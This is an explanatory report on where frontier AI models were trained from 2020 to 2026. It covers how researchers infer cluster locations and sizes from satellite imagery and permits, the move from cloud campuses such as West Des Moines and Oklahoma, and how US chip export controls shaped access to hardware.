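# Where frontier AI training runs have been sited, 2020 to 2026, and why

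## How the location of a training run can be known

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), train frontier AI models, the most capable or most compute-intensive models of their time. They train them in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips and the electrical and cooling equipment the chips need. Some own their machines, and some rent them from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of the large sites that outsiders have identified are in the United States.

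Where a company puts its machines affects which laws apply to them, which power grid supplies them and how easily someone could steal the finished model. Companies seldom say where they trained a particular model, so the public record for 2020 to 2026 consists largely of indirect evidence such as building permits and satellite photographs. Interpreting this evidence requires some knowledge of what the machines do.

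### Training runs and the single campus

A training run is the computation that finds good values for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A large model can have hundreds of billions of them. The chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change each weight so that the model predicts that text better, apply the changes and repeat with the next batch, for weeks or months. One chip could not hold a large model or finish training it in a useful time, so the developer divides the work among thousands. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to its president, Greg Brockman, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days, but gives no source for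 that figure.

At each step of training, the chips have to exchange their results before the next step can begin, so the whole cluster waits for its slowest connection. Short cables inside a building move enormous amounts of data between chips with hardly any delay. The same capacity between two cities costs far more, and the signal takes longer to arrive, so developers long kept each run on one campus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 large AI systems, notes that poor networking leaves chips idle and prolongs a run, although an owner can usually fix it for 10 to 20% of the cluster's cost. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects that even on one campus, clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips will need new techniques to cope with failed hardware and uneven delays between their parts. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have nonetheless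 spread some runs over several campuses, so each of those runs has more than one location.

The description so far fits pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large collection of text and all the chips work in step. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, software scores them automatically, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing, and separate groups of chips can do it with only periodic updates of the weights, so this stage is easier to spread across distant sites than pretraining. Serving users (inference) is the easiest to spread out, because each request needs comparatively few chips and does not depend on other people's requests. Inference also suits different hardware. Nvidia's H20 has a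 seventh of the raw computing power of its H100, but Pilz and colleagues point out that it performs about as well on some inference work because its memory is fast.

One building can do all of this work, at different times or at once. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a public database of such sites, cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that a data center may run many workloads in parallel or divide its chips among several users. A very large site is therefore weak evidence of a very large training run. A developer's statement that it trained a model at a particular site may also refer only to pretraining.

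### H100-equivalents and IT power

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count says little about a cluster. Epoch AI converts capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. Eight bits is a compact way of storing numbers, and to Epoch's knowledge most frontier training runs now use it. Nvidia's data sheet credits the H100 with 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros, which training runs mostly do without. Epoch halves it:

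H100e = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

For example, an entry for March 2026 on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows two buildings in operation, with an estimated peak of 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak rate of one H100, gives 254,674 H100 equivalents (H100e).

IT power measures the same buildings by the electrical capacity, in megawatts, available to servers, storage and network equipment. It excludes cooling, lighting and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates that the two Abilene buildings had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of total power. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Both units give a maximum. Average power consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, and poor software may keep a cluster from reaching its peak computing speed. AMD's MI300X chip has a higher rated speed than the H100,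 but the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Pilz and colleagues cite, judged it less useful for large-scale training.

### Stated, inferred, unknown

Large clusters are easy to locate because buildings of this size are hard to hide, but there is far less public information about which model a developer trained in which cluster. In a version of its database with 96 sites, Epoch AI could name the owner of the chips at 86 and the company using them at 71, and it marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. The database has no field for the models trained at each site.

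This report classes the location of each training run as stated, inferred or unknown. A location is stated if the developer or its cloud provider has publicly named the site. It is inferred if nobody with direct knowledge has named the site, but the developer had access to a known cluster that was running in time and was large enough. All other locations are unknown.

GPT-5.5 belongs in the top grade. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* states that the company trained the model at Abilene, on Oracle's cloud and Nvidia GB200 systems. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is a step weaker, and its location is inferred. Infobae places that run at Abilene too, but doesn't attribute the location to OpenAI. The site had enough capacity, since Epoch's entries put about 509,000 H100e there before an expansion in late October 2026, and 100,000 of Nvidia's recent chips come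 to roughly half of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is an example of the lowest grade because Pilz and colleagues found no cluster to match it.

Company statements can also be unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of its site in Ajman. Khazna announced in a press release on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. Outsiders could detect this exaggeration because steelwork is visible from above, but they have no comparable way to check a company's statement about which model it trained inside a building.

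### From a satellite image to a number of chips

From 2024 onward, Epoch AI's database is the most useful public source on the location and size of clusters. Its figures are only as reliable as the chain of estimates behind them, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. Researchers first gather candidate sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then look for the buildings. When they read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it from an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when a search for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites next door.

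From above, a data center can look like a warehouse, but the combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation distinguishes it. Images taken over several months also date the construction, from the clearing of the land to the last roof. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators, sometimes with blueprints and the owner's name. Generator capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, though at the largest sites it increasingly falls short.

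The step from image to electricity relies on heat. Nearly all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment limits the power of the computers. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts the capacity of a unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

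The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To estimate the whole facility's power demand, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information about the site.

The model can be tested on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling from those dimensions. A permit for the building gives the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion of three gallons per minute to one cooling-tower ton (4,396 watts). This close match confirms only the cooling estimate. The power the building's computers draw and the chips they use must be estimated in later steps.

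The last step, going from power to chips, is the least certain. If a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch calculates the power from their number, which is more reliable. Usually it has to estimate the number of chips instead, by dividing the IT power by the power of one chip plus that chip's share of the server and network equipment. Epoch guesses the type of chip from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. For instance, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of Google's sixth- and seventh-generation chips. A wrong guess can change the result substantially. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes, records that on 6 November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. The power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 MW.

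Epoch reports that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values available for comparison, though Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch has also made a much larger error at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where it at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, far more than a building of that size could use. Such errors are easier to catch with several independent sources. At Abilene, six estimates of the power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

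Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists study, whose author had worked on Epoch's database, concedes that chips are not visible from orbit but defends images as a way to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. In its example, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch's calculations gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. An estimate this rough can distinguish a frontier cluster from an ordinary data center, but it cannot identify a training run by size alone.

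### What the databases miss

On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. In September, with 86 sites, the estimate was 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The missing sites are probably smaller on average, because Epoch looks for the largest sites first, generally those that will reach about 100 MW of IT power, and small data centers are easier to miss. Coverage of the record-holding sites should therefore be better than 46%, at least in recent years. *Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 analysis of the same data, says the data are likely to capture the true frontier only from 2024 to 2028. Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious cooling fans but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

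The sample leans toward the United States. Epoch's first version, in November 2025, tracked American sites, and its method works best where local governments put permits online. Epoch now accepts smaller sites abroad to compensate, but most entries are still American, so a count of its sites by country partly reflects where sites are easier to find. Pilz and colleagues drew instead on announcements, existing lists and web searches for 2019 to early 2025, and found 75% of the computing performance in the United States and 15% in China. They estimate that they captured only 10 to 20% of the world total, and they found similar coverage for China when they compared their data with a market research firm's total for the country. That is some reason to trust the broad proportion, but not the exact figures, because they had almost none of the chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

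Coverage varies even more between companies. Judging by public reports of chip holdings at the end of 2024, the same dataset covered 43% of Meta's H100s, about 5% of Google's and none of Amazon's. Nvidia's customers have some reason to advertise a big purchase, but a hyperscaler gains little by describing chips it runs for its own use.

### Matching runs to clusters

Pilz and colleagues also tried to match the clusters to models. For each of the 25 largest training runs known on 1 March 2025, they searched their dataset for a cluster that the developer had used or could plausibly have used. To avoid circular reasoning, they separated out clusters known only from reports of the training run itself, such as the cluster used for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Those entries add no independent evidence of where the run took place.

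Pilz and colleagues found a confirmed or plausible cluster for 12 of the 25 training runs on their list. About a third of the 25 have official confirmation that the developer used the cluster, though the notes on several of these are still cautious: GPT-4 "likely" ran on a Microsoft cluster in Iowa, and Mistral Large "likely" ran on the Leonardo supercomputer. Three more runs, including Grok-2, have a matching cluster but no confirmation. The other 13 have no identified cluster, and they include all three Anthropic models on the list and three of the four OpenAI models. In a separate list of Chinese runs, Pilz and colleagues report a plausible cluster for about two thirds, though several of those matches are unconfirmed.

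A match does not always reveal a location, because the dataset gives locations for only some of its systems. The entry for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, lists two Meta clusters but does not specify which one was used to train it.

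## 2020 to 2022: runs in the cloud companies' existing data centers

Much of the evidence on training sites between 2020 and 2022 comes from papers about carbon emissions. Calculating a training run's emissions requires knowing where it took place, because they depend on the power grid that supplied it. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) calculated emissions for several large language models. The paper, written mostly by Google employees, lists the state or country of the data center for Google's own models. For GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, it gives the location only as "Microsoft".

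### OpenAI in Microsoft's cloud

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a San Francisco company, and agreed to supply the computing power for its models. In May 2020 Microsoft announced it had built OpenAI a system with 10,000 graphics chips (GPUs), more than 285,000 conventional processor cores and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. The system was part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft estimated it would rank among the world's five fastest publicly known supercomputers. Microsoft declined to reveal the location at the time, according to AP's *Artificial intelligence technology behind ChatGPT was built in Iowa* (2023).

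GPT-3 ran for 14.8 days on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that each chip, with its share of the server, drew 330 watts on average, and that the data center's overhead added 10%. The run's average power follows from these figures:

10,000 × 330 W × 1.10 ≈ 3.6 MW

Over 14.8 days that comes to about 1,290 MWh, in line with the published figure of 1,287 MWh. The two Stargate buildings operating at Abilene in early 2026 had a total capacity about eighty times the run's average power. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) put the run at about 0.012% of Microsoft's energy use for 2020. A large cloud campus could power the run from its existing connection, so Microsoft had little reason to look for a new site to get more electricity.

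GPT-4's training location became public in late May 2023, when Microsoft president Brad Smith said the company had built a data center in Iowa for OpenAI to train the model. Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* places the company's Iowa data centers in West Des Moines, a city of about 70,000 people. OpenAI says training finished in August 2022. Pilz and colleagues rated the match with Iowa only "likely", but Smith was speaking for the company that owned the machines, so this report treats the location as stated. Some of the work may have happened elsewhere, since AP says only that the two companies did "at least some" of OpenAI's training in West Des Moines.

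Where GPT-3 was trained is less certain. Iowa is the best guess, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said so outright. Smith's disclosure doesn't settle the question, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 appear to have used different machines. Lockwood, who keeps a chronology of Microsoft's public statements about its AI machines, lists a separate system for each model. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that the company had delivered the GPT-4 system in 2022, and he compared the size of GPT-3's machine to a shark and GPT-4's to an orca. The evidence for Iowa is that Microsoft says the buildings for a supercomputer there were already in place in 2019, and that the two companies then began to develop a custom system on the site. Katie Mayer, who managed the partnership for OpenAI, also called Iowa the place where their joint work on supercomputers began.

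Part of the machine that trained GPT-4 may since have been put up for sale. In October 2026 about 19,200 of Nvidia's A100 chips were listed on eBay, in servers with a network card that Microsoft uses in Azure. The seller has a warehouse in Minnesota, so Lockwood suspects that the chips came from neighboring Iowa. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence of what the chips were used to train.

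### Google's move to Oklahoma

Google's early runs took place at several sites. Patterson and colleagues report that Google trained T5, a language model with 11 billion weights, in Taiwan in September 2019, and the chatbot Meena in Georgia that December. It trained GShard-600B, a translation model, in North Carolina in April 2020, and Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion weights, in Georgia in October. None of these runs used more than 1,024 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the company evidently had room for runs of this size in several places.

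Emissions differed greatly between those places, which surprised the Google team. Taiwan's electricity produced 0.545 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.177 kg in North Carolina after subtracting Google's purchases of clean power. Some colleagues who read early drafts of the paper switched to a data center with lower emissions to train a large language model. They could have ignored emissions without penalty, so the switch suggests that a company could choose quite freely among its existing sites.

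In 2021 Google began to concentrate its newest chips, the TPU v4, in Oklahoma, where it could buy plenty of wind power. Google's *How we're minimizing AI's carbon footprint* says the company had begun to change where it trained its most demanding models. One of the first trained in Oklahoma was GLaM, which had seven times as many weights as GPT-3. *GLaM* (2021), the paper on the model, dates its training to August and September 2021, and Patterson and colleagues place it in Oklahoma. Emissions per unit of electricity there were about a fifth of the US data center average. Clean power probably influenced where Google put the chips more than where it trained each model, because a team that wanted the new chips had to use a site that had them.

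PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion weights, appeared in spring 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *PaLM* (2023) reports that a training run took place at a Google data center in Oklahoma with 89% carbon-free energy and emitted 271.43 tons of carbon dioxide. This is a secondhand account of Google's figures, but it is consistent with the computing hub that Google presented in May 2022 in Mayes County, Oklahoma, which ran on about 90% carbon-free energy. According to AIwire's *Google Cloud’s New ML Hub Is Largest in World, Mostly Carbon-Free* (2022), the hub had eight groups of 4,096 TPU v4 chips, or 32,768 in all. Google offered this hub to cloud customers, so it may not be the exact system that trained PaLM, but Google did have machines of the right kind and scale in the state.

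### The government machines

These systems were all smaller than the largest government machines of their time, which led Pilz and colleagues' ranking until 2024. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 V100 chips, nearly three times as many as the system that trained GPT-3, and drew 13 MW. China's Sunway OceanLight led in 2021, and Oak Ridge's Frontier, a 40 MW machine that cost about $600 million, led in 2022 and 2023. Governments had built these machines for many kinds of scientific research, so a company that wanted most of a machine to itself for weeks, and again for the next model, had better reason to use a cloud provider.

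BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022 by the research collaboration BigScience, was an exception. It had 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3, and was trained on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French government. The supercomputer's operator, CNRS/IDRIS, is on the Saclay Plateau near Paris, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, says training used 384 A100 chips and 433 MWh, a third of the energy used for GPT-3. French nuclear power kept emissions from that electricity to 25 tons. Meta's OPT, a model of similar size, used less energy but caused 70 tons of emissions because its grid emitted four times as much per kilowatt-hour.

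A public machine could therefore train a model the size of GPT-3 if its owner granted the time. Later French projects also used Jean Zay, but for much smaller models. *CroissantLLM* (2024), a paper on a bilingual model, reports 123,000 chip-hours for the whole project, including experiments. GPT-3's single run took about 3.6 million chip-hours, though on older and slower chips.

| Model | Training | Location | Evidence |
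|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | September 2019 | Taiwan | Stated |
| GShard-600B | April 2020 | North Carolina | Stated |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | Georgia | Stated |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Probably Iowa | Inferred |
| GLaM | August and September 2021 | Oklahoma | Stated |
| PaLM | By spring 2022 | Oklahoma | Stated, at second hand |
| GPT-4 | Finished August 2022 | West Des Moines, Iowa | Stated |
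| BLOOM | By 2022 | Saclay Plateau, France | Stated |

### Why the data centers were already there

Microsoft opened its first data center in West Des Moines in 2012, seven years before its partnership with OpenAI, and later added two more campuses. Microsoft says it was drawn to the city by available land, a skilled workforce, a large fiber-optic network, and reliable and renewable electricity. An ordinary cloud business, which stores files and runs software for other companies, needs these things, and they turned out to suit AI training as well.

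Steve Gaer, the mayor when Microsoft arrived, told AP that the city's willingness to build public infrastructure had attracted the company, and called Microsoft's tax payments toward it "staggering". City officials put the cost of the resulting street and utility projects at around $182 million. The city initially built them for the data centers and expected to recover the money from Microsoft's property taxes over the following years. This arrangement is separate from the tax exemptions many states offer to data centers.

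Iowa's climate saved water and electricity. Microsoft could cool the supercomputer with outside air and needed water only when the temperature passed 29.3°C. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told AP that a Microsoft developer should train in Iowa rather than Arizona, where the same computing used far more water. Even so, Microsoft's Iowa data centers took in about 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, around 6% of the water district's total. That figure covers all of the company's buildings in the area, so GPT-4's share is unknown. The same year, the local water utility said it would consider more Microsoft data centers only if the company could significantly reduce its peak water use.

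Iowa's local grid emitted 0.478 kg of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour in December 2020, more than the US average of 0.429 kg, despite the state's reputation for clean electricity. Patterson and colleagues calculate that Google's wind contracts reduced the figure for its Iowa data center to 0.080 kg. Iowa offered strong wind, including at night, and the chance to buy wind power. Sending electricity over long distances also costs more and wastes more energy than sending data through optical fiber, so a cloud company can save money by building near the power source and connecting the site to its customers by cable.

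Cloud companies also buy much more land than they first need, which lets them add buildings without searching for a new site. This mattered when OpenAI suddenly wanted an unusually large machine. Microsoft designed its 2020 system much faster than supercomputer builders usually do because it could rely on Azure's infrastructure and supply chain, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*. A developer that insisted on training in a country where its cloud provider had no campus would have had to wait for the provider to find land, electricity and fiber there.

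Pilz and colleagues partly attribute American dominance to the cloud industry. In 2019, three US companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had 68% of the world cloud market. US companies also led in AI development, contributing to 338 of the 476 notable models in Epoch AI's records. As large AI systems shifted from governments to businesses, countries with strong public supercomputing but no comparable cloud industry, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, lost ground.

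The American cloud industry may explain how the United States kept its lead once companies owned most of the computing, but the country was already ahead before then. At the start of 2019, it had about 70% of the computing performance in the dataset, while public bodies still owned roughly 60% of the total. A company's share of the cloud market also doesn't show where its computers are, because American companies ran data centers abroad. Google trained T5 in Taiwan and had data centers in Finland and Chile.

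### Delay between chips, to users and to researchers

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Des Moines is roughly 2,500 km from San Francisco, so a signal takes at least 12.5 milliseconds each way, or 25 for the round trip. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a round trip of 40 or 50 milliseconds is more realistic. How much that delay matters depends on what the signal is used for.

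The signal delay between distant cities is far too long for chips that share the work on each layer of a model. In a common method, several chips split every layer and combine their results about four times per layer as a piece of text passes through the model and the corrections pass back. BLOOM has 70 layers, so this takes about 280 exchanges. With 100 meters of cable between the chips, the signals spend a total of 0.14 milliseconds in transit. If the chips were as far apart as Des Moines and San Francisco, the total would be 3.5 seconds, and a training run repeats the process many thousands of times.

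Groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model can be further apart because they combine their results only once per batch, but each exchange involves a lot of data. For 175 billion weights at two bytes each, an exchange comes to 350 gigabytes, which would take seven seconds over one of the 400-gigabit connections in OpenAI's 2020 system. Experts have told AP that such volumes are a good reason to pretrain a model at a single location. But they limit only the distance between the chips in a cluster, which will exchange data equally fast whether the cluster is in Iowa, Oklahoma or France.

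Delay to users matters once a finished model answers requests. A round trip between London and Iowa takes at least 67 milliseconds, a noticeable delay for a search engine that responds in a fraction of a second but a small one for a chatbot that spends several seconds writing its answer. Patterson and colleagues note that applications for the public need data centers around the world to limit this delay, whereas a company can limit training to a few. BigScience, for example, trained BLOOM in France but measured the working model's emissions on 16 chips in Google's us-central1 cloud region in Iowa.

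Researchers lose very little by being far from the cluster. They start a run, read its measurements and change its settings over a network, and a 50-millisecond delay is hard to notice when typing a command. Large files also transfer quickly. BLOOM's weights fill about 350 gigabytes and would take under five minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Its training text, 341 billion tokens (words or parts of words), comes to perhaps 1.5 terabytes and would take about 20 minutes.

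### Engineers in California, technicians in Iowa

GPT-4 is a strong counterexample to the argument that AI clusters have to be close to AI talent. Smith credited the model to "extraordinary engineers in California" but said it "was really made in Iowa". Google's headquarters are also in California, and none of its runs in the table took place there. Patterson and colleagues discuss electricity, land and network delay at length when they explain where a company can train its models, but they never mention distance to its researchers.

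Microsoft listed a "skilled workforce" among its reasons for choosing West Des Moines, meaning the people who keep the buildings running. In 2023, about 300 full-time employees worked at its Iowa data centers, supporting all of its cloud business there, including OpenAI's system. More than 800 people worked on construction. Microsoft also trained technicians through a program with local colleges. One student, who had shown little interest in computers beyond video games, began classes in early 2022 and had a job at a West Des Moines data center by December. A region without a technology industry can evidently train some of these workers within a year, though experienced electricians and cooling engineers take longer.

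Someone has to be on site to replace broken parts. BLOOM's 384 chips had one or two failures a week. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,000 would have 26 to 52 a week, or four to seven a day. Few of these repairs are urgent if the cluster has spare machines. At Jean Zay, software switched automatically to backup servers and saved the state of the model every three hours, so a failure would destroy little work. *BLOOM* also describes stoppages of 5 to 10 hours caused by a software bug and problems with disk space. Engineers can fix a bug like that remotely, so a site mainly needs technicians, electricians and guards nearby.

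## 2022 to 2024: scarce and export-controlled chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success created more demand for AI chips than Nvidia, which makes most of them, could meet. Through 2023 and much of 2024, a company with money, engineers and an empty data center could not train a frontier model until it had tens of thousands of Nvidia's chips. Google was the main exception, because it had its own chips.

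### Who received the chips

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The chips are small and valuable enough to fly anywhere, so American buyers' location gave them no advantage. The difficulty was getting enough chips. Pilz and colleagues collected public estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, although a higher estimate for 2024 would bring the two-year total to 4.5 million. Meta's two main training clusters had 24,576 H100s each, together about a tenth of the 2023 shipments, though some of the chips may have arrived in early 2024.

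Microsoft was probably the largest buyer. The bank UBS thought Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues used that share to estimate that it had between 475,000 and 855,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Figures from Citi, another bank, imply that Microsoft paid about a third less than other customers. Meta reported 350,000 H100s, Apple had around 180,000, and CoreWeave, a young American company that rents out Nvidia chips, had about 175,000. In 2024 alone, Amazon bought 200,000 and Google bought 170,000. Google also had perhaps four million of its own TPUs, which it did not sell. Nobody outside these companies can verify the numbers.

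The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent were also among the large buyers, with 310,000 and 230,000 chips respectively. These counts cover Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes both the H100 and the much weaker H20 made for China. If all of Tencent's chips were H20s, they would have had the computing power of only about 34,000 H100s.

Scarcity also made buyers less willing to wait for a site. The hardware for one of Meta's clusters cost about $900 million and needed about 40 MW of power. If such hardware loses its value evenly over four years, each idle month costs about $19 million. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, 40 MW costs about $1.8 million a month, so a company that waited an extra month for free electricity would need more than ten months to recover the loss. A finished building was therefore worth more than a cheap location, and the American cloud companies already had large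 campuses at home.

### The rules on sales to China

The US Commerce Department issued its first chip export rule on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations analysis arguing for keeping the controls, describes the first rule as a ban on chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. The rule's two criteria were how fast a chip calculated and how fast its connection to other chips was. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections.

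ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates, largely from Epoch AI's data, how many of each chip Chinese customers bought legally:

| Period of sale | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| After October 2023, to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

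In the year after the first export rule, Chinese customers bought about two and a half times as much computing power from Nvidia as in the two years before it. Slower connections between chips make a large training run less efficient, but the rule did not stop China from buying chips suited to training.

The revised rule, in force from November 2023, limited chips' arithmetic speed much more strictly. It stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China, and Nvidia replaced them with the much slower H20. To match the rated speed of one of Meta's clusters, a Chinese company would have needed about 164,000 H20s, plus the servers, cables and electricity to run them.

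Smuggled chips covered part of the shortfall. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank cited by ChinaTalk, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk questions how useful these chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia would not repair them. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries.

China's own chips were a poor substitute for Nvidia's. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered around a million chips to China. The 910B performs 16-bit arithmetic at 38% of the H100's speed. Huawei could not easily make more, because export controls also covered the machines used to make advanced chips, and fewer than half of the chips from its Chinese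 manufacturer reportedly worked. Developers complained that Huawei's software crashed often and was poorly documented. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out only in January 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will still produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

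### Licenses for the rest of the world

The October 2023 rule also required licenses for chip exports to some countries outside China, including the Gulf states. Exports to Japan, Canada, Australia and most of Europe did not need them. By 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further by issuing the AI diffusion rule. It required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and approved data center operators. American companies that wanted a general approval to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule also covered exports of the weights of advanced models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect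 AI*, exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule therefore never stopped anyone from choosing a site, although it may have affected plans for a few months.

The Trump administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and replaced it with narrower controls. Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that these shipments require monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has its own license requirement with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American developer can put a cluster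 in Malaysia with some paperwork, or in most of Europe without a license for the destination.

The new rule also restricts who can use chips in a foreign data center. Suppliers need a license if they know that the center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Under earlier official guidance, selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to the export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

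The rules for sites inside China have loosened a little. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, after the administration announced it would allow sales of the H200. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders were still unconfirmed.

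### Where the models of the period were trained

Researchers can often identify the cluster or cloud company used to train a model from these years, but much less often the campus. Pilz and colleagues say that Meta trained Llama 3 70B on one of its two large clusters, but they name no campus for either cluster in their notes on the models. xAI trained Grok-2 on Oracle's cloud, and an Oracle cluster of H100s fits the description of the run, but nobody has confirmed the match. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B fits a CoreWeave cluster called Eos-DFW, whose name suggests a site in the Dallas and Fort Worth area of Texas.

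Mistral, a company in Paris, likely trained its first Mistral Large on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Bologna, Italy. If so, one of the 25 largest known runs took place on a European government machine as late as the winter of 2023 to 2024. Leonardo has A100s, the generation before the H100, so Mistral would have avoided the worst of the shortage. Pilz and colleagues did not identify the cluster used to train Mistral Large 2, the model's successor.

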